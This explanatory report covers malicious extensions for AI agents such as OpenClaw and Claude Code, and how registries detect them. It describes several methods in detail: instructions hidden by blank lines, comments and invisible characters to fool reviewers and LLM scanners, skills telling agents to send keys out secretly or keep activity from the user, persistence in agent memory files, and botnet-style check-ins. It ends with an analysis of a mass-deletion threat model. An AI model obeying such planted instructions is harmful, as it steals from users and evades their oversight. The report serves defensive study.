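# Detecting and disrupting malicious extensions in AI agent ecosystems

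## AI agent extensions and the remote control of malware

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses and carries out actions on a computer. It can run commands, edit files, send messages and query other services. An extension is any third-party add-on that changes what an agent knows or can do. People usually find extensions on a registry, a public site from which they can install them. Most extensions do routine, useful things, but some steal passwords, and some let an outsider remotely control the computer or the agent itself. Defenders try to keep malicious extensions out and, when that fails, to find the outsider's connection and cut it.

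Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, appear repeatedly in the evidence. OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and briefly Moltbot, runs on the user's own machine, and its users get most of their extensions from a registry called ClawHub. Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Both can act on files with the user's own access. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a report from Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, states that unless the user confines OpenClaw to a sandbox, an isolated environment, an attack can reach almost the entire system.

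### Kinds of extension

The simplest kind of extension is the skill, a folder built around a text file, SKILL.md, that contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also support it. Li et al. (2026) contrast it with older designs such as ChatGPT plugins, which give the model a set of functions and specify the exact input each one accepts. A skill instead gives the agent written guidance, and the agent works out what to do with it. Any script in the folder runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges, as Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), so it can read or delete anything the user can.

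An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It can run on a remote machine or on the user's own computer. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe these servers as code on separately administered machines, which is true of a server that a company runs for its customers but not of a local one. Anthropic's reference for plugin authors includes a local server that Claude Code launches with a command. Such a server starts automatically once the user enables the plugin that contains it, and it then has the user's access, like any other program the user starts.

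A hook is a command that the agent's software runs at a set moment, without the model deciding whether to run it. Anthropic's guide suggests harmless uses, such as formatting a file after every edit. According to PromptLayer, a company that sells tools to developers, hooks run with the user's full permissions and no sandbox.

Installing one plugin can add skills, hooks and MCP servers together. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article for the software company Red Hat, Kapner (2026) warns that a plugin gives a stranger's code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep passwords and keys.

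Add-ons for code editors carry a similar risk. An add-on for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code can do anything the editor can do, including running other programs and sending data over the network, according to the editor's *Extension runtime security*. Of these kinds of extension, only the remote MCP server runs outside the user's machine.

### From publication to action

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a harmless skill, named code-review. The skill declares that it needs to read files and run commands. Its instructions are to read the source files in a folder, run a bundled analysis script on each, and write a report of the findings.

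Suppose the author publishes the skill on ClawHub, which is open to publishers at large. It then goes through an automated audit. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that the audit mainly checks whether the skill's name, summary, requested access and actual content fit together. A code reviewer that needs to read files and run a script fits well enough. The release gets a label such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and OpenClaw cautions that even Pass is no guarantee. A ClawHub audit from May 2026 states that ClawScan, the registry's own reviewing system, "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes."

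Human checks on ClawHub listings mostly happen after publication. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report a listing, and the registry can then hide it or ban its publisher. The rules also cover disputes over names, which matter because users rely on names. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, June 2026) reported the practice of claiming a publisher name that users will associate with somebody else.

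Other registries and marketplaces might not check the same folder at all. The registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com build their listings by crawling public code repositories, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found in January 2026 that neither enforced any vetting. Claude Code plugins are distributed through marketplaces, which anyone with a code repository can host, according to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*.

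The user makes the final decision to install an extension. Claude Code opens a pane that lists the skills, hooks and servers a plugin will add, but for a marketplace outside Anthropic's own, the pane may show only a notice that the components "will be discovered at installation," according to Anthropic. The user can install the plugin without opening its files. Kapner asserts that most developers install without reading any of the source, which is plausible but is an impression not backed by a survey. An employer may never learn of the installation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that when someone copies a skill from a public repository, the company's monitoring system records no event.

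The agent loads skills in stages. It first reads only each skill's name and description. When the user asks for a code review, the model matches the request to the skill's description, reads the full instructions, and runs the script if the task requires it. The model selects the skill on its own, and no person rereads the instructions before they take effect.

The user may get another chance to stop an attack when the agent tries to act. By default, Claude Code can only read, and it asks before it edits a file or runs a command, though Anthropic also lets users have actions approved automatically. A user who approves the analysis script has agreed to run a file, but may have no idea what it contains. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this mismatch between what users approve and what skills do the consent gap. Their example is a demonstration by Cato CTRL, the research team of a network security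 company, in which a skill for making GIF images silently downloaded ransomware. They also write that one approval gives a skill lasting permission to read, write, download and connect without further prompts. This claim goes further than Anthropic's account of Claude Code's defaults, and fits best where the user has switched the prompts off or where a single approved script does all the damage. OpenClaw users have less protection. Version 2.0 includes a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

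### Harm through code and harm through prose

A malicious skill can hide its purpose in a script. Liu, Chen and colleagues show a skill presented as a calculator that contains a reverse shell deep in its Python file. A programmer who read the file would find the reverse shell, which opens a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the user's machine.

In February 2026, VirusTotal analyzed a skill that contained almost no code and delivered malware through its setup instructions. The skill, named "Yahoo Finance," offered stock-market data, and no antivirus engine flagged it. The instructions required the user to download a program from an unrelated site and run it. On a Mac, the final payload was Atomic Stealer, a well-known program that steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

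A skill's written instructions can also do harm without any malware. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a ClawHub skill named money-radar that claimed to compare banks and brokers. Its instructions had the agent fetch a product list from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always use the referral links in that list. The user got what looked like advice, and the publisher collected commissions. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation by editing the list. A search for forbidden operations finds little in such a case, because following a skill's instructions is normal behavior for an agent.

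Older kinds of add-on do not have this second route. According to Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ*, a browser add-on runs inside the browser's sandbox and declares which sites it needs to read, and Google combines automated and manual review. Software packages, ready-made components downloaded from registries such as npm, are closer to skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues rate both as having full power to execute code and minimal vetting. In their comparison, the two differ in autonomy, because a package executes its code, whereas an agent interprets a skill's text and decides what to do next. Unit 42 adds that language runtimes and containers often restrain conventional malware, but this only weakly distinguishes packages from skills, since packages commonly run with the developer's own access.

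The older registries were not safe either. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite research in which about three quarters of malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, reached end users. The better-defended registries have tools that skill registries mostly lack. Microsoft's marketplace for editor add-ons scans each release with several antivirus engines before publication and runs it in a clean virtual machine to watch its behaviour. It also keeps a block list, and the editor automatically uninstalls any listed add-on.

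### The vocabulary of remote control

Criminals controlled other people's computers remotely long before AI agents existed, and the terms for it also apply to agents. For example, opening an email attachment that looks like an invoice might install a small program, which adds itself to the computer's scheduled jobs so that it starts again after every reboot. This is an example of persistence, which is anything that lets malicious code or instructions survive a restart or the removal of the thing that brought them in.

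Every ten minutes the program sends a beacon, a short request for commands, to a server that the attacker rents. The server usually replies with no commands, but one night it sends one to collect the saved browser passwords and send them back. The connection that carries the requests, the commands and the stolen passwords is the command-and-control (C2) channel. A group of infected computers controlled by the same attacker through such commands is a botnet. The program might instead lie dormant until a trigger, such as a certain date, a message or a remote command, makes it act.

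Real malware often uses only some of these parts. An infostealer such as Atomic Stealer can do its damage in one run, so it has little need for further commands. The early malicious skills on ClawHub also varied in which parts they used. Some posed as automatic updaters and, besides fetching malware, registered a scheduled job that kept the C2 channel working even after the user deleted the skill's folder. Unit 42 reports that another group of skills sent stolen cryptocurrency keys out through the messaging service Telegram, so they did not depend on the servers that the other skills shared.

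The terms used for remotely controlled malware fit agent extensions less exactly. Each time money-radar ran, it fetched a fresh file that its publisher controlled. This is close to a beacon and its reply, although Unit 42 classifies the case as affiliate fraud. Unit 42 also uses the term "AI botnet" for a case in which a skill's instructions led many agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. Nobody had broken into those machines, since their owners had installed the skill themselves, but one operator was still directing many agents at once.

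### How the registries grew and began to screen

In December 2025, two months after the skill format appeared, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 from the same two sites. The count for skillsmp.com rose from about 15,000 to 73,000, while the count for skills.rest fell slightly. Such sites list whatever their crawlers find, so these totals are weak evidence that the number of skills doubled in a month. After removing duplicates, dead links and other unusable entries, Liu, Wang and colleagues had 31,132 skills left.

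The security firm Koi Security counted 2,857 skills in the ClawHub registry on 1 February 2026 and judged 341 of them malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Nearly all of the 341 came from a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. By June the registry had grown to 67,453 skills.

The February findings led to the first systematic screening. According to OpenClaw's description at the time, ClawHub packed each skill into a single file, computed its digital fingerprint and looked it up on VirusTotal. If the fingerprint was unknown, ClawHub uploaded the whole package, and a language model summarised what the skill would actually do. ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, added a warning label to those judged suspicious and blocked downloads of those judged malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw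 acknowledged from the start that a harmful instruction in plain language would not match any virus signature.

ClawScan was meant to fill that gap by having a language model judge the skill as something an agent will read. It was running by 25 February, the date of a verdict in ClawHub's *clawnedhub* (2026). By April the checks also included a search for typical patterns of prompt injection, which is text written to override an agent's instructions. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that these checks stopped crude attacks that write malicious commands directly into the document, but also describes a remote-control backdoor that passed them. Unit 42 likewise found five malicious skills still available between February and May.

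In June ClawHub added SkillSpector and Skill Cards, both from the chip company NVIDIA. SkillSpector is a scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. Its findings alone do not block a skill. Skill Cards are standard documents that record who published a skill, what it can do and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw also said that every skill now had to pass a check before publication, whereas in February the VirusTotal scan had run after a skill was published.

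The set of scanners has since changed again. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal beside SkillSpector and ClawScan's risk analysis. By late November, OpenClaw had replaced VirusTotal in the list with A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent, the company that had published the April bypass. The maintainers' test procedures do not name VirusTotal either, which suggests that ClawHub has dropped it from the audit altogether. A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan and cannot block an installation on its own. It also cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent ships a fix.

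Anthropic has taken a narrower approach. Its scanner checks third-party skills and plugins when someone in an organisation uploads or edits them, and blocks those that fail. It has been on by default since October 2026 for Enterprise plan customers who had not already chosen a setting, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. It does not check MCP servers, anything the organisation installed before the scanner was on, or skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API. For skills uploaded through the API, Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends that a person read every file and run the scripts in a sandbox first.

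## How malicious extensions hide, keep contact and act together

An attack through an extension can have four stages: placement, dormancy, contact and activation. During placement, the extension gets onto a machine. During dormancy, it does nothing that the user would notice as harmful. It then contacts its operator, and on activation it does what the operator wants. Many attacks skip a stage or two. An infostealer, for example, often goes straight from placement to activation. An agent enrolled in an operator's network may collect harmless messages for weeks before it receives a harmful order, and it may never receive one.

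### What each stage does and what it leaves behind

An operator places a malicious extension by publishing something that looks useful and waiting for people or agents to install it. Some malicious skills do what they advertise. For example, better-polymarket, a skill described in VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), fetched real odds from a prediction market. At this stage, defenders can examine the files and the publisher's name, which the operator has to make public. A good clue is a request that the advertised job doesn't explain, such as a weather tool asking to read a file of passwords. Download counts are a poor guide to whether a skill is safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security company AIR built a harmless test skill that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached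 26,000 agents.

A fully dormant extension makes no requests and runs no programs, so network monitoring will not find it. It may still have changed something on the disk, for example by adding a scheduled job, a line in the agent's memory or a login key. The skill evilweather offered a one-line command that displayed the weather in London and then added its author's key to the list of keys that the machine accepts for remote login. The author could then log in without the agent or the skill. Anyone monitoring the list of accepted keys would see the new entry. VirusTotal calls the skill a proof of concept, and it would fail on a machine that accepts no remote logins. If a dormant extension has changed nothing else on the machine, the only evidence is in its own files.

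The extension or the agent keeps contact by sending beacons to the operator's server, sometimes after registering under a name. Defenders can see these outgoing beacons, often sent at regular intervals to an address unrelated to the user's work. Unit 42 advises defenders to compare every outside connection with the skill's documentation and treat any mismatch as a sign of risk. Regular timing alone is weak evidence, because email and calendar programs also contact their servers on a schedule.

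When a malicious extension activates, the agent or a program bundled with the extension does something the user did not ask for, such as giving an outsider command-line access, sending out passwords or sending money to a stranger's wallet. On a single machine, this can look like an odd decision by the model. If fifty agents do the same thing within an hour, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Instructions that a reviewer does not see

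The operator has to keep the harmful part of a skill unnoticed until it activates. That part can be in the skill's instructions, its bundled code, content the skill fetches later, or behaviour that waits for a trigger.

The best figures concern malicious instructions and come from VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), which follows the company's analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to its service. VirusTotal judged 6,637 of them malicious. Of those, 62% contained no malicious code and instead carried harmful instructions as ordinary prose in their documentation.

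The 6,637 are about 18% of the skills that VirusTotal analyzed, but the files that reach a malware-scanning service are not a random sample of the market, so this percentage can't be applied to all published skills. The security company ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills and flagged just over 3,000, or about one in 300, as directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). ESET put about 25,000 others in a separate "suspicious" category, so the two companies may also define "malicious" differently.

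In most of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's collection, anyone who opened the files could see the harmful instruction, though its author might have worded it to look routine. Only 90 skills, or 1.4% of the malicious ones, put the instruction where a reviewer was unlikely to see it. VirusTotal treats this figure as a minimum because it counted a skill only if the hidden text was itself the instruction that its system had flagged.

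In 56 of the 90, the author had placed the instruction below 78 to 825 blank lines. A reviewer who scrolls down sees the documentation end and stops reading, and an automated scanner that reads only the first part of a long file may also miss the instruction. One such skill retrieved health statistics from the World Health Organization. After 733 blank lines, its last line had the agent report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the real figure was. Another skill helped users write sales emails, and its hidden last line had the agent send an outside address a blind copy of each email with the user's research file attached.

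A further 28 skills hid instructions in comments, which are notes marked so that web pages don't display them. The registry's page and a code editor's preview leave comments out, but the agent reads the raw file, including the comments. Four skills named api-helper claimed to help configure connections to other services. A comment halfway through each file contained instructions for the agent to send all the access keys it could find to an outside address, which it described as standard security practice, and not to mention the address to the user.

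*When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of whether models obey such comments. The researchers added a hidden comment to a harmless code-formatting skill, ordering the model to list the machine's settings, read password files and send data to an outside server. They then asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. With the clean skill, both models asked for the code. With the comment added, both proposed at least one of the forbidden actions. When the researchers added a warning to treat skills as untrusted and blocked access to sensitive files, both models ignored the hidden instructions and told the user about them. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model named a forbidden tool, whether or not the tool ran. They recorded only a yes or no for each model, so the results do not show how often the attack works.

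The remaining six skills in VirusTotal's count used characters that most programs do not display. A line of these characters looks empty to a person, but some models can read it as text. *Scary Agent Skills*, a security researcher's post on the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates the method by adding invisible instructions to a genuine OpenAI skill. It lists Gemini, Claude and Grok among the models known to interpret such characters as instructions. The six skills contained only four distinct hidden messages, and some of those were harmless demonstrations, such as opening Calculator.

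One of the six, agent-hardening, was presented as a security tool that checks an agent's memory files for hidden characters. Its own title and headings contained 888 of them, which spelled out an order to save a line to the agent's permanent memory and end every future reply with a certain phrase. The visible text ended with a note to automated reviewers that the skill had already passed an audit and should be marked safe. The note was aimed at scanners that use a language model, because they might follow instructions in the files they check.

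Invisible characters can also hide visible text from automated searches. One text-cleaning skill had 79 of them scattered between the words of a paragraph that instructed the agent to send keys to an outside site. A person could read it normally, but a program searching for the phrase "API keys" would not find it. All three methods are simple to detect once a defender knows about them. VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file to its very end, and removing invisible characters and surplus blank lines before any scan.

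### Malicious code in a working tool

Bundled code lets an operator hide the harmful part in a working program. The main file of better-polymarket has more than 460 lines of valid, well-organized Python. The attack starts in a function whose name suggests routine preparation. The script calls that function before it reads the user's request, so an agent that runs the script only to display its help text still triggers the attack. The function calls a second one later in the file, which contacts the attacker's server and runs whatever it returns. When VirusTotal queried the server, it returned a single line that opened a reverse shell and detached it from the agent's session, so the shell can stay open after the agent has finished. A defender would see a command-line process that keeps running after the task that started it has ended, and a connection to an IP address rather than a domain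 name.

The skill rankaj worked in one step. It fetched real weather data, attached the contents of the file where OpenClaw users typically keep their access keys, and sent everything to an outside address. The traffic looked like an ordinary exchange with a weather service. The sign of theft was on the machine, where the skill opened a file that a weather tool has no reason to open.

Other operators exploit the fact that many scanners skip files above a certain size. The skill omnicogg, which downloaded the Atomic Stealer malware, had 22 megabytes of meaningless characters in its README, normally a short text file. The security company JFrog disclosed the skill in March 2026, yet Unit 42 found it still available for download in mid-May, with a clean result from VirusTotal's scan. The padding is easy to spot, since hardly any legitimate README is that large.

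A campaign that AIR named TrojanPony used a genuine, digitally signed software updater as cover for a malicious library. Its fake copies of popular coding skills contained the two side by side, and the updater loaded the library when it started. AIR found the kit in 487 public code repositories on 26 November 2026, most of them copies of other repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). One of the skills was still on the registry skills.sh, where it had passed three separate security audits.

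### Content that arrives after the inspection

A malicious skill can contain nothing harmful itself and fetch the harmful part later. Some early malicious skills for the Mac sent the agent to a page on a paste site, where anyone can post text publicly, to get the next step. The attackers could change the malware by editing that page, without touching the published skill. In May 2026, Unit 42 found two more skills built this way, both posing as assistants for stock traders. They followed the pattern of the ClawHavoc campaign but used a new server and a different infostealer. Until mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit had given one a Pass and the other no verdict.

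This kind of concealment limits what a scanner can establish, because the operator can change what is at a web address after the scanner has checked it. The money-radar skill's remotely edited list worked the same way. Operators can also replace the skill itself. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described research by Zenity Labs on attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. In the first two cases, the skill leaves a trace when it downloads from an address that its advertised task does not need, often before it does anything useful.

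### Behaviour that waits

An extension can also be harmless until some condition is met. The condition may depend on the operator, as with wake-up, a skill presented as a collective consciousness for AI agents. It installs a file of standing instructions. Every four hours, the agent processes the file, uploads text, checks for updates and collects new instructions from the project's server. VirusTotal thought the content at the time looked like an art project or a social experiment, but the operator could make the next set of instructions harmful without changing the setup on the user's machine.

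The dormant part of an extension can remain after the extension is deleted. OpenClaw loads certain text files every time it starts, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, and AGENTS.md, which contains rules for its conduct. The installer for devinism, a skill that describes itself as an AI religion, wrote reminders into both files. Deleting the skill's folder might leave those lines in place, and the agent would keep reading them. The changed text is the only trace, since no process keeps running and no beacon is sent. The skill's author called it benign, but an attacker could use the same method to tell an agent to stop asking for permission before it runs commands.

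In October, VirusTotal examined a skill that gave the agent a reason to keep returning to a discussion site called ClawNotes. The skill invited the agent to browse the site between tasks and added that the human did not need to know. It then had the agent save a note in its memory about unread replies from other users, so the agent would be reminded to go back each time it read its memory. VirusTotal did not count such cases because simple rules could not reliably separate them from honest skills, which also mention memory files and use words like "silently."

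Some conventional malware evades testing by checking whether it is in a sandbox, or by sleeping until a sandbox run is likely to be over. The waiting in these examples has little to do with such evasion. None of the skills that VirusTotal described in February or October evades sandboxes in these ways, though skills that do it well are also the least likely to appear in such a study.

### ClawSwarm and the question of consent

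ClawSwarm is a network in which AI agents collect tasks from a central server. In April 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that 30 skills, downloaded about 9,800 times in total, connected agents to the network. Each connected agent registered with the server and then checked for tasks every 30 minutes. The download total doesn't measure how many agents enrolled, because one person may download several of the skills and some people never run what they download.

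*ClawSwarm*, the ClawHub registry's audit page, describes how the skill that shares the network's name enrols an agent. A script names the agent using files in the agent's workspace or details of the computer. It sends the server that name, a description of the agent and a list of what the agent can do, then saves the secret key that identifies the agent from then on. At each check-in, the agent fetches a page of instructions written for that agent and, if it follows the skill, carries them out.

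A sympathetic reading is that this is an open experiment in cooperation between agents. The project had public documentation, and the skill connects to the network openly, according to the audit itself. All 65 antivirus engines that checked the skill rated it clean. Volunteer computing projects, in which people lend their machines to research, also have thousands of computers collect work from a central server, and they are not considered botnets.

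The less sympathetic reading starts with the lack of consent. According to Manifold, the users of these skills had not knowingly enrolled their agents, whereas people who join a volunteer computing project know they have joined. The agents registered on their own after reading the skill. The tasks are also open-ended. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, described the scheduled briefing as a command-and-control pattern because the server's operators can change what an agent does at any time after the skill has passed its review. It also flagged the skill for first promising earnings and reputation, then making regular obedience a condition of getting them.

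The October analysis by VirusTotal gives the second reading more weight. It found 14 skills, including a blockchain query tool, that had usable documentation followed by a single hidden comment on the last line. The comment gave the addresses for registering with the ClawSwarm server and checking in. VirusTotal counts these skills as malicious and labels the blockchain tool a backdoor. The comments may be innocent, since programmers often use comments to hold technical details for machines. It is also uncertain how many agents would act on the comment, because it lists addresses without a plain-language instruction. Still, a user who read the registry's page for one of these skills would not have learned about the network, so it is hard to call the project fully open.

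Defenders do not need to determine the publisher's motives, because an agent that takes instructions from a stranger's server every half hour is a risk even if the stranger means well. The server could change owners or be hacked. ClawHub advises users who want to take part to treat each briefing as untrusted and to require their own approval before any step that involves messages, credentials or money.

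### letssendit and the operator who waited for a crowd

The letssendit skill, which created the "AI botnet" that Unit 42 described in June 2026, recruited agents for the launch of a meme token, a cryptocurrency whose value depends on little except attention. Each agent followed the skill's instructions and sent some of its owner's SOL, another cryptocurrency, to a wallet that the operator controlled. The operator then waited for enough agents to join.

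The launch platform prices each token with a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy more, so the first buyer pays the least. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought at the lowest price and only then allocated tokens to the agents whose money was in the pool. Unit 42 calls this front-running, using advance knowledge of other people's orders to trade ahead of them. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the coordinated buying for real enthusiasm. As their purchases raised the price, the operator could sell at their expense.

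Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme run through a network of agents, and regards it as new. It describes the design in more detail than the damage, and does not report how many agents joined, how much they paid, or who the victims were. The skill was publicly available, so the method was released outside the laboratory, but how well it worked is unknown.

Each payment came from an agent with legitimate access to its owner's wallet, and on any one machine it would look like a small, somewhat unwise investment. An investigator can see the pattern only by comparing agents or looking up the receiving wallet. SOL payments are on a public ledger, so the investigator can see many small sums arriving in that wallet before the launch.

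### Four ways to activate many agents

ClawSwarm and letssendit differ in what makes the agents act together. ClawSwarm's operator can post an order that every agent collects at its next check-in. If agents check in every 30 minutes at unrelated times, the order reaches them after 15 minutes on average and reaches every running agent within 30. On wake-up's four-hour schedule, it would take up to four hours to reach them all. Defenders would see similar actions spread over one check-in interval, each shortly after a request to the same server. Some published skills contain channels that can send orders this way, and money-radar used one to distribute its referral links. Neither VirusTotal nor ClawHub records a harmful order for ClawSwarm or wake-up.

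Extensions set to activate on a particular date need no order from their operator. Conventional malware has used this method for decades. The Michelangelo virus, found in 1991, overwrote data on infected computers that people started on 6 March. Every copy acts on the same day even if defenders have cut all connections to the operator, and there is no earlier traffic for them to detect. However, the operator cannot call the attack off, and a careful reader can find the date in the files. None of the malicious skills that VirusTotal and Unit 42 describe in detail waits for a calendar date. Some of them contain scheduled jobs, but these only repeat a check-in or a download.

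In a threshold scheme such as letssendit, the attack begins once enough agents have joined. The operator keeps the count, so a defender who analyzes one copy of the skill cannot tell how close the attack is to starting. However, each registration or payment during recruitment leaves a trace. A defender who finds the scheme early can also keep the number down by removing agents, though an operator who notices may decide to attack with fewer.

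An attack can also spread from agent to agent, with each agent acting when it is reached, so no central order is needed. This takes hours or days, and investigators can sometimes trace the activity back from one agent to the one before. The clearest published example is again wake-up. Its instructions pressed the agent to recruit others, and its server recorded who had referred whom and counted what the project itself called infections. VirusTotal describes the mechanism but does not report how many agents it reached. Related attacks on developers have spread further. Tencent notes that GlassWorm, an attack through add-ons for code editors, has spread across different editors, and the TrojanPony attacker used a stolen access token to put the malware into 20 developers' own repositories.

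The evidence for full self-copying between agents is stronger in the laboratory, where researchers have had malicious instructions pass from one AI email assistant to the next. An attacker may also be able to reach many agents without any spread between them. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests in which agents asked to fetch a popular project or skill sometimes invented a wrong name for it. An attacker could register such a name in advance, a technique the researchers call HalluSquatting.

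## Choosing where to break the attack and limiting what extensions may do

A defender can stop an attack at any stage that the attacker cannot bypass. Finding such a stage takes care, because a dormant instruction can reach many agents by several routes, and a control that closes one route may leave the others open. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats this as a problem in logic and considers a worst case in which many agents that have behaved normally for months receive a common signal and start deleting everything they can reach. Matsuoka calls this case Order 66, after the command in Star Wars that turns an army against its commanders. Matsuoka ran no new experiments, but took attacks that other researchers had demonstrated separately and worked out which defences would stop them in combination.

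### Six conditions and three routes

The attack needs all six of these core conditions:

- Implant: a harmful conditional rule is present somewhere in the agent system, whether in the model, its memory, its configuration or an extension.
- Dormancy: the rule survives, without showing itself, until the attacker needs it.
- Trigger: something the agent reads or observes activates the rule.
- Authority: the software around the model lets the activated agent carry out a harmful action.
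- Reachable target: something valuable lies within the scope of that action.
- Failed recovery: detection, containment and restoration do not keep the damage from becoming lasting or widespread.

Matsuoka imagines a company that runs the same agent on its developers' laptops and in its cloud administration. A popular skill contains a rule to delete every code repository and backup within reach when certain terms appear together. Months later, somebody, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, puts those terms in a routine-looking email, which the agents read automatically. Agents with cloud credentials start deleting, while those that can only draft text do no damage. If the same credentials cover the backups, the company may be unable to restore what it lost.

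To do harm on a large scale, the attack must also reach many agents. Matsuoka distinguishes three routes:

- The release route: a popular model or extension carries the rule to many agents, and a later broadcast, such as a mass email, triggers it.
- The seeding route: agents start out clean and pick up the rule later, for example from shared memory or a document they save. A broadcast then triggers it.
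- The peer route: an infected agent passes the rule or its trigger to other agents, which pass it on. This route needs no broadcast.

### The smallest sets of controls that close every route

All three routes depend on the six core conditions, so a defender can stop the attack by reliably removing any one of them. If the defender can't be sure of doing that, they have to close the routes instead.

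The peer route depends only on spread between agents, so the defender must always block that spread. The release and seeding routes both need a broadcast trigger, so the defender can close them either by blocking broadcasts or by blocking malicious releases and seeding separately. This gives two more sets of controls that work. One blocks broadcasts and peer spread, and the other blocks malicious releases, seeding and peer spread. Both sets are minimal, because dropping any control reopens at least one route.

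| What the defender blocks | Release route | Seeding route | Peer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases only | Closed | Open | Open |
| Trigger broadcasts only | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Spread between agents only | Open | Open | Closed |
| Trigger broadcasts and spread between agents | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Malicious releases, seeding and spread between agents | Closed | Closed | Closed |
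| Any one core condition | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Scanning releases can close only the release route. Even a perfect scanner on ClawHub would not stop a clean agent from later saving a harmful rule it found in a shared document. Filtering prompts at best blocks trigger broadcasts and leaves the peer route open. In practice, a filter will miss some broadcasts, because a trigger can be a date, an ordinary combination of words or the presence of a particular tool.

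Scanners and filters target the implant and the trigger, and removing either would in theory stop the attack. But to remove the implant, a defender would have to be sure that no harmful rule exists in any model, memory, configuration file or extension, which nobody can check. Matsuoka puts more trust in controls on authority, reachable targets and recovery, because a program outside the model can enforce them with fixed rules. For example, such a program can determine whether an account may delete a backup, while a scanner can often only estimate whether text hides a harmful purpose.

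Good recovery keeps the loss from becoming permanent or spreading, but it does not undo the first deletion, and restoring a backup does not make a stolen password secret again. For theft, Matsuoka lists separate conditions: access to a secret, a trigger, authority to act, a permitted way out of the network, and somebody able to receive the data. Breaking any of these stops the leak. An egress allow-list restricts the way out by limiting an agent to approved outside addresses.

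The derivation is elementary, as Matsuoka acknowledges, and it holds only if the model includes every route and the controls have no gaps. It is useful in practice for showing which combinations of partial defences still leave attackers a route.

### How spread between agents can sustain itself

An infection spreading by the peer route may grow or die out. If all agents were alike, it would tend to grow whenever each infected agent lastingly compromised more than one other before somebody removed it. Real fleets contain different kinds of agents, and Matsuoka shows with a small example that looking at each kind separately can be misleading.

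The example has networked agents, which can write to shared memory or send messages, and more isolated agents, which still use some of the networked agents' output. The table gives the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes. Matsuoka invented all these inputs for illustration.

| Spread from one infected agent | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| a: networked to networked | 0.75 | 0.35 |
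| b: networked to isolated | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| c: isolated to networked | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| d: isolated to isolated | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Spectral radius | 1.092 | 0.381 |

The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of infections multiplies in each generation, once the mix of the two kinds of agents has settled. The infection grows if this factor is above one and dies out if it is below one. The formula is (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc))/2, which gives (1.20 + √0.97)/2, or 1.092, before controls and (0.47 + √0.0849)/2, or 0.381, after controls.

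Without controls, the infection can sustain itself only when both kinds of agent are present, since a and d are both below one. If it starts with 100 networked agents, they infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, 115 in all, and those infect about 126 more. With the controls in place, 100 infected agents infect 43 others, which then infect about 17.

When a and d are both below one, the infection sustains itself exactly when bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). Before controls, one infected networked agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − a), or 4, infections among networked agents, counting itself and all later spread among them. Each of these infects 0.40 isolated agents, making 1.6. Spread among isolated agents multiplies that by 1/(1 − d), to about 2.9, and each of those infects 0.55 networked agents. The original infection therefore produces 1.6 new networked infections, so the infection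 sustains itself. The condition gives the same result, since bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375. After controls, the values are 0.008 and 0.572, so the condition no longer holds.

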